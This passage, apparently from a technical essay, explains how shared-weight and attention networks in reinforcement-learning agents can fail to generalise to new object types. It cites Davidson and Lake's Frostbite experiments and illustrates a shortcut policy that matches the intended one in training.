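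The summing formula shows why a new kind is harder. If $\phi$ compares a key's colour with the colour on the panel, it can handle a purple key even if there were none in training. But $\phi$ might have learned separate rules for blue, green and red. Both versions output the same vectors for the familiar keys, and both still work with two green keys or ten. When the panel shows purple, the first version outputs the purple key's position, while the second may output (0, 0) and leave the agent without a target. Sharing weights between entities doesn't determine which version the network learns.

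Some designs rule out the first version. Derstroff and colleagues' network receives each object's type as a list with a 1 in the position for that type and 0 everywhere else. The list of types is set before training, so it has no position for a new one. The agent in the game of tag coped with new numbers of distractors, but that test involved no new types.

Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes, eats fish and avoids dangerous animals. Some agents received extra images showing where the objects in each of eight categories were. After the same amount of training, these agents averaged 14,277 points, compared with 9,748 for agents that received only the ordinary screen.

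Davidson and Lake then surrounded the player with aliens from Space Invaders, which the agents had never encountered. The agents with extra images predicted a high return when the aliens appeared in the image for edible animals, and a low return when they appeared in the image for dangerous ones. They responded sensibly to an unfamiliar picture only because the experimenters had already labelled it as edible or dangerous. Without those labels, the agents would have had to work out from the aliens' behaviour whether to eat or avoid them.

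The labels weren't enough in a harder test either, because they identified every object but didn't show how the objects' arrangement affected the outcome. Davidson and Lake placed the player on a single ice floe among crabs and added more floes, which in one version formed a route to safety. The agents' predictions for that version barely differed from their predictions for the versions in which the player was certain to die.

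### The same treatment for every entity, and the wrong goal

A network with shared weights can also implement the brightness policy on the three-key grid. Suppose the keys' brightness is 1.0 for blue, 0.7 for green and 0.4 for red, and the attention exponent is ten times the brightness. The attention weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, so the agent goes to the blue key. The result doesn't depend on the order of the list, and adding a fourth key requires no new network weights. The agent applies the same rule to every entity, but the rule ignores the panel.

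Even with attention, this shortcut policy earns as much reward in training as the intended one. Attention may even make the shortcut easier to learn, since it can easily pick the largest value from a set. The designer still has to vary the order of the keys.
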